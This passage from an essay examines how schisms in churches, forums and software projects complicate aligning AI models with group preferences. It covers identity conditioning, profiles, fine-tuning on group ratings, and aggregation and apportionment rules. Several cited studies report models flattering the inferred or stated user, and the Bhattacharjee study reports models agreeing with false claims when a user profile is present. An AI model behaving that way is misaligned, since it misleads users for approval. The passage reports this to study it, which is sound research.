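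Programmers call such a copy a fork, and some forks can be reversed. In December 2014, developers of Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript on servers, launched a rival version called io.js because they objected to one company's control of the project. The two projects merged the following year under a new foundation that gave contributors more say. A single case proves little, but the merger is what we would expect if the developers' main grievance had been their lack of say. Churches and parties that split have more to undo before they can reunite, including separate buildings and salaries and years of public insults.

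Discussion forums split when some members open a new space with the same subject and different moderators, without copying anything. *Schism Begets Schism*, an essay about online communities, argues that such splits are hard to stop once they start. Its main example is the discussion site LessWrong, whose writers dispersed to other places. The essay says the site has still not fully recovered. Others reply that several small forums with different rules may suit people better than one large forum. This seems right for many readers, who can follow them all, but less helpful for a group that needs everyone in one conversation.

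That reply depends on people belonging to both sides after a split. A party or a church usually expects exclusive loyalty from its members, while a forum or a software project rarely does. It is harder to know how often people keep both memberships, because the studies of schism measure intentions, choices of companion or the creation of new organisations, not how many people belong to both sides. Researchers could use forum data to count accounts that post in both places, though someone who posts in the rival forum may be there to argue with its members.

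The number of leavers who keep their old membership affects the result of training. The assistant stopped permitting eggs because all thirty of the first leavers gave up their membership. If ten of them had joined the new society and kept their old membership too, the old society would have had forty relaxed and forty strict members, and the retrained assistant would have permitted eggs in half its replies. The two membership lists would also have added up to 110, although there were still only 100 vegetarians.

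### The groups that stayed together

Most research on real schisms starts with a group that split and looks back for the reasons. Studying only groups that split cannot show whether a suspected cause made splitting more likely. Suppose researchers examine thirty societies that split and find that in twenty-seven of them many members had felt the group was losing its identity. Suppose also that a thousand similar societies held together. If many members felt the same way in 900 of those, a society had a 2.9 per cent chance of splitting whether or not the feeling was present. If they felt it in only 100, the chance was 21 per cent with the feeling and 0.3 per cent without it.

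Ordinary disagreement is probably common in groups that survive. *Feeling in and falling out* (Village, 2007) surveyed 404 lay Anglicans in England. Those with a stronger sense of belonging disagreed less often with their local church's teaching, but occasional disagreement was common. Finding disagreement in a group that split therefore doesn't show that it caused the split. Experiments such as Hart and Van Vugt's avoid this problem by assigning people to groups with or without conflict, but the participants had no reason to care about those groups.

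*Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990* (Sutton and Chaves, 2004) is the best large study that includes groups that never split. Sutton and Chaves followed 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations year by year and found 68 schisms. On average, a denomination had about a 0.8 per cent chance of splitting in a given year. They also tested what raised or lowered that chance.

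Wars, immigration and recent schisms in other denominations had no detectable effect, and neither did the number of potential members. The denomination's own history mattered more. Sutton and Chaves argue that leaders provoke schisms when they try to consolidate power, and that founding a denomination or merging two of them does this by asking local congregations to accept a new central authority. A schism has the opposite effect for a while, because it separates the people who were fighting. The coefficients of their model, in a version that considers only the type and timing of the last such event, imply these yearly chances of a split:

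| Years since the last event | If it was a founding or merger | If it was a schism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Among these churches, those that have recently split appear less likely to split again than those that have just formed or merged, but the difference disappears after about twenty years. Its size is uncertain, since the standard error on the initial effect is about half the effect. The finding may also not apply to forums, where people can start a new group in an afternoon. Even in the riskiest year in the table, more than 94 per cent of denominations did not split, so a developer who treated every merger as a sign that a schism was coming would nearly always be wrong.

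Size and outside ties also mattered. Sutton and Chaves expected larger denominations to split more often because they contain more varied people. They expected members of the liberal National Council of Churches to split less often, reasoning that liberal churches tolerate dissent better. According to a summary by the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre, members of the liberal council did split less often, while membership of the conservative National Association of Evangelicals made no difference. This indirectly supports the importance of voice, although federation membership is a crude measure of how a church treats its dissenters.

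One of Sutton and Chaves's historical cases shows why disagreement is a poor warning sign of a split. American Methodists had disagreed about slavery since they founded their church in 1784. A compromise of 1816 barred slaveholders from church office only where state law allowed them to free their slaves. In 1844 a southern bishop became a slaveholder by inheritance and marriage. He lived in Georgia, which forbade freeing slaves, so he had broken no rule, but the church's General Conference tried to remove him. By 1846 the southerners had formed their own church. Sutton and Chaves conclude that the immediate cause was the attempt to assert central authority, since the disagreement was already sixty years old.

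George (2023), in *Ministering at the Altar of Slavery*, compared four Protestant denominations, only some of which split over slavery. The ones that split were those whose leaders could not repress abolitionism, and theology did not explain the difference. This seems to conflict with the psychological model, in which members who cannot voice dissent are more likely to leave. Perhaps dissenters need some freedom to speak in order to find each other, and are most likely to organise a schism when they have that freedom but no hope of winning. Four denominations are too few to establish this. But if repression did hold some churches together, their unity was not evidence that their members agreed, and an AI model trained on what those members felt able to say in public would mainly have learned the views their leaders permitted.

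## How models are conditioned on group identity, and what is lost

Once a developer has decided which vegetarians an assistant should follow, the usual way to apply their preferences is conditioning, which makes the assistant's answers depend on information about the user or the user's group. The simplest method is to add a sentence describing the user to the prompt. An application can also save such facts and insert them before every question. For a deeper change, a developer can train the model further on ratings from one group, or connect a general model to a pool of smaller models that each represent a community.

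All of these methods rely on a group label, and labels go out of date when a person leaves the group, or when the person stays but the group changes, so that the same name covers different people with different views. Deleting the label from a profile is enough when someone leaves, but it doesn't correct a model that learned what "United Methodist" means from text written before that church split.

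### A sentence about who is asking

An identity stated in the prompt adds a few words to the text the model continues, without changing the model's parameters. The effect ends with the conversation, but it can be large. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put political questions to six models, varied what the person asking said about themselves, and collected 30,990 responses. For their main comparison, they used the 500 American poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, and recorded which party's supporters each model's answer resembled more.

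When the user stated no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of these questions. When the request began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. Substituting "progressive Democrat" raised it only to between 85 and 93 per cent. The answers moved about eight times as far toward those of the stated party with the Republican prompt as with the Democratic one.

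Some of this asymmetry arises because a model that already sides with Democrats three times in four cannot move much further towards them. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models' default answers also reflect an assumption about who is asking. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. With no identity stated, the models picked the Democrats' favourite answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a declared progressive and 19 per cent for a declared conservative. When asked to describe the person who had stated no identity, the models nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. However, a model's output about its own expectations may not reveal what drives its answers. Törnberg and Schimmel also accept that the models may have treated a statement of conservative identity partly as an instruction to give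 a conservative answer.

Whatever the cause, an outdated party label would affect some users more than others. Based on these figures, a former Republican whose assistant still used the old label would get answers very different from those an unlabelled user gets, while a former progressive would notice much less difference.

An answer can also move towards Republicans without matching what Republicans believe. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether naming a group brings a model closer to that group's actual judgements. They gave 23 open-weight models 7,210 texts that people had already rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale. Without a demographic profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. For models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile made almost no difference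 on average to how closely their ratings matched the group's, but the match improved for White people and men and worsened for Black people, Asian people and women.

The losses were largest for offensiveness. The table compares how far each group's offensiveness ratings differ from the average rater's with how far naming the group changed the instruction-trained models' ratings. All ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1.

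| Group named | Group's actual difference from the average | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Naming Black raters correctly raised the models' ratings, but by 50% more than the actual difference. Naming women also raised the ratings, though women hardly differed from the average. On this task, raising a rating generally took these models further from the human ratings. As a result, naming Black raters left the models about 0.3 points further from those raters, on the five-point scale, than naming no group. The error is modest, but a method meant to represent a group should bring the models closer to it. The human figures are also rough, because each text had only about six ratings in all.

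Occhipinti and colleagues found that profiles helped every group in versions of the same models without instruction training, so they suspect that this training causes the imbalance.

Models can also produce group differences where people show none. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people abstract art and inkblots. Some participants gave their own associations, and others predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or Democrats, would see. The researchers then used two language models to classify the responses by party from the words alone. Accuracy was no better than chance for people's own associations (46 and 49 per cent), but rose to 57 and 65 per cent for people's predictions and to 84 and 90 per cent for predictions by GPT-4o mini. Training on the responses of actual participants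 did not remove the exaggeration. The study tested only two fairly small models, and larger ones may do better.

Testing a label once doesn't settle how a model will treat it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 57 personal attributes changed the answers of small open models. When the prompts were reworded, new estimates predicted the answers better than rescaled old ones in all six pairs of models tested. Patterns found in one model also added little when predicting another. A developer who has checked how an assistant responds to "Methodist" may have to check again after an update, even if Methodists themselves haven't changed.

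### A saved profile

A profile is the same kind of text, but software stores it and inserts it before each question. The user may have typed it once, or the application may have assembled it from earlier chats. A group label can stay in the profile after the user has left the group, without anyone noticing.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages in which synthetic users made claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. Placing the user's profile directly before the message made models about 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they should have corrected the claim or responded with caution. Earlier conversation full of personal details also increased this kind of agreement, even when the details were about someone else. A profile that no longer fits the user may therefore still make an assistant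 too agreeable.

Profiles can improve a model's guesses about what people believe, but the usual way of measuring that improvement is misleading. Suppose ten vegetarians rate the acceptability of eggs from 1 to 5, with two people choosing each number. A model that answers 3 for everyone matches the group's average exactly, but it is right about only two people and makes the other eight look more typical than they are.

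Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, turned this idea into a measure, the homogenisation rate:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,d(m_u, c_g) < d(h_u, c_g)\,\big].$$

Here $h_u$ is the set of answers person $u$ gave, $m_u$ is the set the model gave for that person, and $c_g$ is the centre of the person's group, which is the median answer to each question. The function $d$ measures distance, and the bracket equals 1 when the model's answers are closer to the centre than the person's own answers are. $H$ is therefore the share of people whom the model portrays as more typical of their group than they are. It is 80 per cent in the egg example.

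To set a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues replaced each person's answers with those of someone else in the same group. The replacement was nearer the centre about half the time, so the baseline is 50 per cent. But the measure doesn't show whether a model represents individuals correctly. A model that assigned each person the answers of a random member of the same group would also score about 50 per cent and reproduce the group's whole spread of opinion, while being wrong about nearly everyone.

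### Matching the group and misreading the person

The profiles came from 1,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each listed a person's age, education, occupation, continent, social and economic status, and immigration status. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions under three conditions: with no information about the person, with the profile, and with a conversation in place of the profile. In the table, "match" is the average correlation between a model's answers and the person's own, where 1 is perfect. The dialogue columns average two sets of conversations, one about careers and one about investments.

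| Model | Match, no information | Match, profile | Match, dialogue | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
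| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |

The profile improved the match for five of the seven models, and all five homogenised more than the human baseline. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to check whether the groups themselves were responsible. For all six attributes, the same five models homogenised more with the true labels than chance would explain. The larger model homogenised more than the smaller one in both the Llama and Qwen families.

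High rates of homogenisation partly reflect sensible guessing. If a model knows only that someone is a middle-aged graduate in Europe, its best guess will often be an answer near the centre of that group, though it would be a mistake to treat that guess as the person's view. But sensible guessing cannot explain every case, because giving Qwen2.5-7B the profile made it match individuals less well, and it still homogenised 69 per cent of them.

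Dialogue lowered the rate for all seven models, from an average of 66 per cent to 44. Zhong and colleagues argue that a short list of traits calls up a stereotype, whereas a conversation mixes the same facts with evidence about the individual. In a smaller test with 80 conversations by actual users, the answers of all four models tested also moved away from the group centres, and the shift was clear in three.

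A model can move away from the group centre without getting closer to the person. When given dialogue, four of the seven models matched individuals slightly worse than when given no information. The topic of the conversations may explain this, since people reveal little about their religion or trust in government when they discuss investments. The conversations were also simulated, with another model, GPT-5, playing the users. The experiment gives good evidence that dialogue weakens the influence of a group label, but much less evidence that it helps a model learn what a particular person thinks.

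Adding more to a profile does not always help either. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 statements of a person's values as a form of memory, alongside the profile, homogenisation rose from 81 to 93 per cent. They tested only one model, and they derived the statements from survey answers that vary with demographic group. Even so, a memory that condenses months of conversation into a few traits could work as one more group label. The model would then treat someone who has left the vegetarian society more like a typical member.

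### Identity that changes with the setting

A profile can be wrong for part of the day even if nobody has left anything. The same woman may answer as a nurse at work and as a parent at home. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that identity is a state which a situation brings out. They criticise simulations that give each artificial person a fixed written profile, and describe behaviour instead as

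$$B = f(T, I, S) + e.$$

Here $B$ is what someone does at a given moment. It depends on the person's stable traits $T$, the identity $I$ active at that moment, the situation $S$, and chance $e$. A fixed profile supplies the traits and the prompt supplies the situation, but neither specifies the active identity.

Two vegetarians can have the same profile, both relaxed about eggs, yet one becomes strict when she cooks for her mother and the other when he posts in the old society's forum. A model that receives only the profile and the situation can reflect how relaxed vegetarians usually behave in a forum, but it cannot distinguish these two. Harry and Feng prove a general version of this. If neither the profile nor the person's choice of situation carries any information about how that person differs from others of the same type, the model's output has zero covariance with those differences,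 however large the model is.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption. A profile that mentioned the mother's kitchen would violate it, as Harry and Feng acknowledge, but they also show that a small leak of information allows only a small correlation. The proof is therefore strongest against thin labels such as party or religion. It also concerns simulated people, whereas a live user can tell the assistant what they want at that moment.

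Their first test used three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's posts coming from different forums. After a correction for the small number of posts per person, stable differences between people accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in personality scores. In simulations with fixed profiles, the figure was 91 per cent, or 80 per cent when the prompt also named the forum. Choosing an identity to suit each forum lowered it to 29 per cent. Errors in judging personality from a single post count as variation within the person, so the 1 per cent may understate how stable people are, but no plausible correction would bring it near 91 per cent.

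None of the designs predicted how particular people would depart from their type. The average correlations were all below 0.03, and the design with changing identities had the lowest. That design made simulated people more changeable, but their changes did not match those of real people.

In a second test, Harry and Feng tried to reproduce a survey of Black Americans' reactions to advertisements for a clinical trial. Simulations with fixed profiles matched the direction of five of six published effects, but matched none after one sentence about the advertisement's theme was added. The design with changing identities matched two, though it did reproduce the effect of trust in the healthcare system on people's ratings. Harry and Feng make a good case against treating identity as fixed, but their alternative isn't ready to replace fixed profiles.

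The difference matters in practice for people who belong to both sides of a schism. If someone remained a member of both vegetarian societies, the right label for them may depend on which society's forum they are writing in, but a profile with one line for "community" can list only one society.

### Training on one group's ratings

Fine-tuning on a group's ratings changes the model's parameters, so the prompt no longer has to name the group. The developer instead uses the group label to choose whose ratings to train on. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives,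 and White or Black participants.

The copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between White and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

These gaps do not show that training on one group's ratings produced better behaviour. Conservative and Black participants had been readier to call the same responses emotionally aware, so they probably applied a lower standard. Another model, GPT-4o mini, also scored the results and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. But Occhipinti and colleagues found that other models' standards resemble those of White, college-educated raters. If the same is true of GPT-4o mini, it may have given higher scores to copies trained on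 ratings from similar people.

Raters within each group also disagreed substantially. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A model trained on "women's ratings" therefore still learns from conflicting judgments, as does a model trained on everyone's.

How Ali and colleagues handled that disagreement affected toxicity more than whether they used women's or men's ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 when they replaced each response's ratings with the majority rating, and 4 when they used only responses on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating also leaves more examples to train on, which may account for some of the advantage.

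When a group changes, a fine-tuned model keeps its raters' earlier views. After the first thirty relaxed members left the vegetarian society, most of the remaining members were strict, but its assistant would have kept permitting eggs in 96 per cent of replies until someone retrained it. Users could not have corrected this by editing a profile.

A community's habits of response may also carry over to new disputes. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) adapted models to Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers and to American liberals and conservatives, either with prompts or by training on posts from before a chosen event. They then suppressed the models' knowledge of the event and asked about it with identifying details removed. One event was the Bucha massacre, which Russian bloggers had tended to treat as a conspiracy, while Ukrainian bloggers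 stressed evidence and moral condemnation. The adapted models still reacted much as their community had.

The result from Gerard and colleagues seems to imply that a model trained before a schism would answer a later question as the undivided community would have, though they did not study a community that had changed. They also cannot rule out that some knowledge of the events survived. But the adapted models reacted fairly consistently even without the facts, so a developer might not notice the problem by looking for inconsistent answers.

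### A pool of community models

A developer can also leave the main model alone and consult separate models of each community. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, trained six small models on news or social media from the American left, centre and right. When a user asks a question, each small model writes a comment and the large model reads them. It can summarise all the comments, follow the one that best fits a requested perspective, or answer once for each comment and combine the results:

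$$d = \sum_i w_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distribution of answers the large model gives after reading community $i$'s comment, and $w_i$ is that community's share of the population, such as the proportion of voters registered as Democrats.

This design looks well suited to groups that split, because a developer can add a model for a new group without retraining the rest. Feng and colleagues tested something similar by adding a model trained on texts about Asian or African cultures. The system's answers moved 5 to 7 per cent closer to survey results from countries in the region concerned, and its fit to other countries held up. But adding a model doesn't guarantee that its views will reach the user. When the large model summarised the community models' comments, only about half of the comments were reflected in the final response. About a third of the sentences in that response contained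 material that no community model had supplied.

Keeping a community's old model after a split can also distort the total. The original 100 vegetarians favoured permitting eggs in 58 per cent of their choices. Suppose the developer adds a model for the thirty who left, who favour it 90 per cent of the time, and reduces the old society's weight to 70 per cent but keeps its old model. The combined figure is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.58, or 68 per cent, even though the 100 people's views have not changed. The leavers are counted once in their own model and again in the old one, which was trained on their choices when they were members. To remove the error, the developer has to retrain the old society's model on the people who remain.

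### When the record is thin

All these methods need some record of what a group prefers, and small groups tend to leave less of it. CommunityBench, Lin and Wei's benchmark, covers 6,919 Reddit communities with 12,149 test items. A language model summarised each community's shared values from its 50 most popular posts, and how its members talk to each other from the leading comments in a discussion. Lin and Wei gave these profiles to 17 models and, in one task, asked them to pick the community's preferred answer from about four candidates. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

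Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, which Lin and Wei attribute to a shortage of data. They call the drop significant but don't say how large it was. Models did better with raw conversations than with a summary, and better with a summary than with only a forum's basic description. This ordering supports their explanation. Small forums may also be harder to predict because their subjects or customs are unusual, in which case more data would solve only part of the problem.

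If a shortage of data is the main cause, a split could turn one well-documented group into several poorly documented ones. This is an inference, because Lin and Wei did not follow any community through a split. A new vegetarian forum would begin with no popular posts, and its early record would be accurate but very short. The old forum would keep its long archive, but a profile built from its 50 most popular posts would be partly wrong because it would include some that the leavers had written or voted for.

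Models might also confuse the two successor groups. In another CommunityBench task, models had to identify which community had produced a given pattern of votes. GPT-4o was right 84 per cent of the time, and it kept 92 per cent of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes, so it seems to have relied mostly on the subject and wording of the posts. Two vegetarian societies would discuss much the same subject in much the same words, and differ mainly in which answers their members approved of.

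Some schisms do leave plenty of evidence, such as Forward in Faith's campaign material and the votes of the departing Methodist congregations. A developer could use this material to describe a new group before it has an archive of its own. But the people who organise a departure usually write the statements that explain it, and these statements may be a poor guide to members who followed because of a friend, a building or a dislike of the old committee.

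## How a split changes each group's weight

Even if the developer of a national assistant knows exactly what the members of every vegetarian society want, the developer must still decide how much each society counts. Suppose there are two societies, A with 600 members and B with 400. A then divides into three societies of 200 after a quarrel about its magazine, but no member's preferences about the assistant change. A's original members keep 60 per cent of the weight if every member counts equally, but their share rises from one half to three quarters if every society counts equally.

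Training can magnify that change. Suppose A's members are relaxed about eggs and choose the qualified yes 90 per cent of the time, while B's are strict and choose it 10 per cent of the time, the same rates as earlier. With equal weight per society, their preferences cancel out before the split, and the assistant permits eggs in half its replies. After the split, the qualified yes wins 70 per cent of the weighted comparisons, and the same training as before (a $\beta$ of 10) leads the assistant to permit eggs in more than 99.9 per cent of replies. With equal weight per member, it permits them in 96 per cent of replies both before and after the split.

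A rule is split-invariant if dividing a group on paper, with nobody's preferences changed, leaves the outcome unchanged. Write $P$ for everyone's preferences, $G$ for the list of groups and $F$ for the rule. Then

$$F(P, G) = F(P, G')$$

must hold whenever $G'$ comes from dividing one or more of the groups in $G$. Equal weight per member passes, because the list of groups plays no part in the calculation. Equal weight per society fails. The test doesn't cover splits after which people change their minds or stop giving feedback.

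### Dividing a limited budget

The creditors of a bankrupt firm have a similar problem. They are owed more than the firm has, and under some rules a creditor can gain by dividing one claim among several subsidiaries. Suppose each of the 1,000 vegetarians offers to make one comparison, but the developer can pay for only 600. The proportional rule accepts the same fraction of each society's offers. The constrained equal awards rule accepts the same number from each society, up to the number it offered. The constrained equal losses rule rejects the same number from each society, up to the number it offered.

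| Rule | Comparisons from A | Comparisons from A's three successors |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 360 | 360 |
| Constrained equal awards | 300 | 450 |
| Constrained equal losses | 400 | 300 |

Equal awards produces the same jump from one half to three quarters. Equal losses puts A at a disadvantage when it splits, because three societies each bear a loss that A bore only once. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) has the smallest example of both effects. Dividing a claim of 2 into two claims of 1 is advantageous under equal awards, and combining two claims of 1 is advantageous under equal losses.

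O'Neill proved in 1982 that, given modest conditions such as treating equal claims equally, the proportional rule is the only one under which merging or splitting claims never changes the total award. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) recounts this result and describes compromise rules that resist merging when money is short and splitting when it is more plentiful. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) studied a related test in which claimants move parts of their claims among themselves, as A's successors could do by trading members. They applied the test well beyond bankruptcy.

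These results leave little choice to a developer who sets weights from membership figures alone, because any rule other than equal weight per member will reward splitting or merging in some cases. The developer has more options if they also use information about what the members want.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a model to do as well as possible by whichever group it serves worst:

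$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$, and the last term penalizes moving the model $\pi$ away from its starting point. At each step, the training program finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise that reward. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the same idea to training without a separate reward model.

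The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several rough reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They then refit each model to the raters assigned to it and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. However, the developer must choose the number of groups in advance.

Their experiments, in which GPT-4 acted as the raters, show why a minority might want such a rule. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices correctly. When the first group was ten times larger, that fell to 42 per cent, worse than chance.

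The finished models are harder to compare. In one test, a model given ordinary training on the ten-to-one data gave better answers than the starting model 55 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. The worst-off-group method scored 57.5 and 60. But it appears to have learned from evenly balanced raters, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on balanced data, which scored 56 and 52. Each test also used only 50 prompts. The method probably helps the minority, but by less than the 15-point gap in the ten-to-one comparison.

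If A's three successors all have the preferences A had, a worst-off-group rule gives the same result as before, because repeating A's score doesn't change the lowest score. If the successors' preferences differ, the result can change. For example, suppose the assistant's possible policies range from 0 (never permit eggs) to 10 (always permit them). All of B's members want 2. In A, 200 members want 5, 200 want 6 and 200 want 10, for an average of 7. If a group's dissatisfaction is the distance between the policy and the group's average, the best policy for the worst-off group is the midpoint between the lowest and highest group averages.

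| Rule | Before the split | A divides into three identical mixtures | A divides by opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over members | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average over groups | 4.5 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Worst-off group | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

When A divides by opinion, the society that wants 10 becomes the extreme group opposite B. The policy moves from 4.5 to 6, and its distance from B grows from 2.5 to 4. One member who wants 10 could have the same effect by resigning and registering a society of one, because the rule doesn't depend on a group's size. Worst-off-group rules are therefore split-invariant when the new groups are exact copies of the original, but not in general.

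Clustering raters by their choices removes part of this problem, since registering a new society doesn't change the clusters. But the developer still decides how many clusters to look for, and going from two to four can have the same effect as a split, even when the same people make the same choices.

A split also leaves less data for each group. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the worst-off-group objective has become the standard approach to fairness between groups with different preferences, but its estimates of what each group wants are inaccurate. The paper proposes learning what the groups have in common and using it to improve every estimate. This would matter more after A's split, because a group of 200 usually gives a noisier estimate than one of 600. If the estimate made one small society look unhappier than it was, the whole assistant would shift towards it.

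### Seats on a panel of raters

A developer might prefer a small standing panel of raters, with seats for each society, to a sample of all the members. The method then has to round each society's share to a whole number of seats, and the direction of the rounding determines whether a society's members gain seats by splitting.

The D'Hondt method, which many countries use to fill their parliaments, awards seats one at a time. For each seat, it divides every group's size by one more than the number of seats the group already has, and gives the seat to the group with the largest quotient. The table shows the quotients for a panel of six, with the winning quotients in bold.

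| Group | ÷1 | ÷2 | ÷3 | ÷4 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the split | **600** | **300** | **200** | **150** | 4 |
| B, before the split | **400** | **200** | 133 | 100 | 2 |
| Each successor of A | **200** | 100 | 67 | 50 | 1 |
| B, after the split | **400** | **200** | **133** | 100 | 3 |

A's people fall from four seats to three. The last seat now goes to B, because its quotient of 133 is higher than the 100 each successor has for a second seat.

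The Adams method divides by the number of seats a group already has. For a group with none, that means dividing by zero, which the method treats as an infinitely strong claim, so every group gets one seat before any group gets two. On a panel of four, A's people rise from two seats to three:

| Group | First seat | ÷1 | ÷2 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the split | automatic | **600** | 300 | 2 |
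| B, before the split | automatic | **400** | 200 | 2 |
| Each successor of A | automatic | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| B, after the split | automatic | 400 | 200 | 1 |

Jones, Ohlinger and Wilson (2025) prove in *Sequential Apportionments from Stationary Divisor Methods* that Adams gives each group one seat, then hands out the rest in exactly the D'Hondt order. Adams rewards splitting because each new group automatically gets a seat.

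D'Hondt has the opposite effect because it rounds down. Flis, Slomczynski and Stolicki (2018) compare it to a shared meal in *Pot and Ladle*. Each party puts about half a seat into a common pot, roughly what it loses by rounding, and takes out a share in proportion to its votes. Before the split, A puts in 0.5 seats and takes 60 per cent of a pot of 1, so it gains 0.1. After the split, its successors together put in 1.5 and take 60 per cent of a pot of 2, so they lose 0.3. Averaged over panels of many sizes, A's people therefore lose 0.4 seats by splitting.

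A formula in Janson (2011), in *Asymptotic Bias of Some Election Methods*, covers both cases. If two parties with vote shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ merge, their average gain in seats is

$$\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - p_i - p_j),$$

where $c$ is 1 for D'Hondt and 0 for Adams. The Sainte-Laguë method has a $c$ of one half, so on average neither merging nor splitting pays. It still isn't split-invariant, because the average hides gains and losses on particular panels. In the vegetarian example, Sainte-Laguë takes A's people from four seats to three on a panel of six, but from two to three on a panel of four. On a panel of several hundred, changes of this size would hardly matter.

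Balinski and Young (1977), in *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems*, say a method encourages coalitions if parties never lose seats by merging, and encourages schisms if they never gain seats by merging. D'Hondt and the other methods here are divisor methods. D'Hondt is the only divisor method that encourages coalitions and gives every party at least its exact share rounded down. Adams is the only one that encourages schisms and never gives a party more than its exact share rounded up. *Beyond Lower Quota* (2026) notes that Sainte-Laguë is the only one under which moving a seat from one party to another can never bring both closer to their exact shares.

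*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) examines Poland's 2023 parliamentary election, in which three opposition parties considered a joint list but ran separately and won 157, 65 and 26 seats. Poland allocates seats by the D'Hondt method in each region. Combining the three parties' votes in each region would have gained seats for all of them, assuming every voter would have accepted the joint list.

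Balinski and Young thought that political stability usually favours methods that encourage mergers. That argument makes sense for a parliament, which has to support a government, but it is weaker for a panel that only compares answers. A developer who doesn't want to influence how vegetarians organise themselves would do better with a large panel and Sainte-Laguë.

Members could also elect raters by name. *Phragmén's and Thiele's Election Methods* (Janson, 2016) describes two nineteenth-century systems in which party labels have no formal role and voters can combine candidates from any parties. If A's people kept voting for the same candidates after the split, the result would not change. But if each successor society voted only for its own list, both systems would match D'Hondt's result, and A's people would again drop from four seats to three.

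### Letting favourite answers define the groups

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no group labels and instead treats everyone with the same favourite answer as one group. Ideally, the model would give each answer in proportion to the number of people who rank it first. The paper's weaker requirement, population-proportional alignment, is that each answer's share of replies be at least a stated fraction of its supporters' share of the population.

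The ideal is unattainable because developers usually have only comparisons between pairs of answers, which don't always reveal people's favourites. Suppose half the population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair is then tied at 50 per cent. Every pair is also tied if half rank them Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y, but Y is now the favourite of half the population, when before it was nobody's.

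Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits. If 60 per cent of people prefer some rival to an answer, that answer can be the favourite of at most 40 per cent. Let $u_i$ be the smallest share of people who prefer answer $i$ in any of its pairings. The model gives answer $i$ with probability

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

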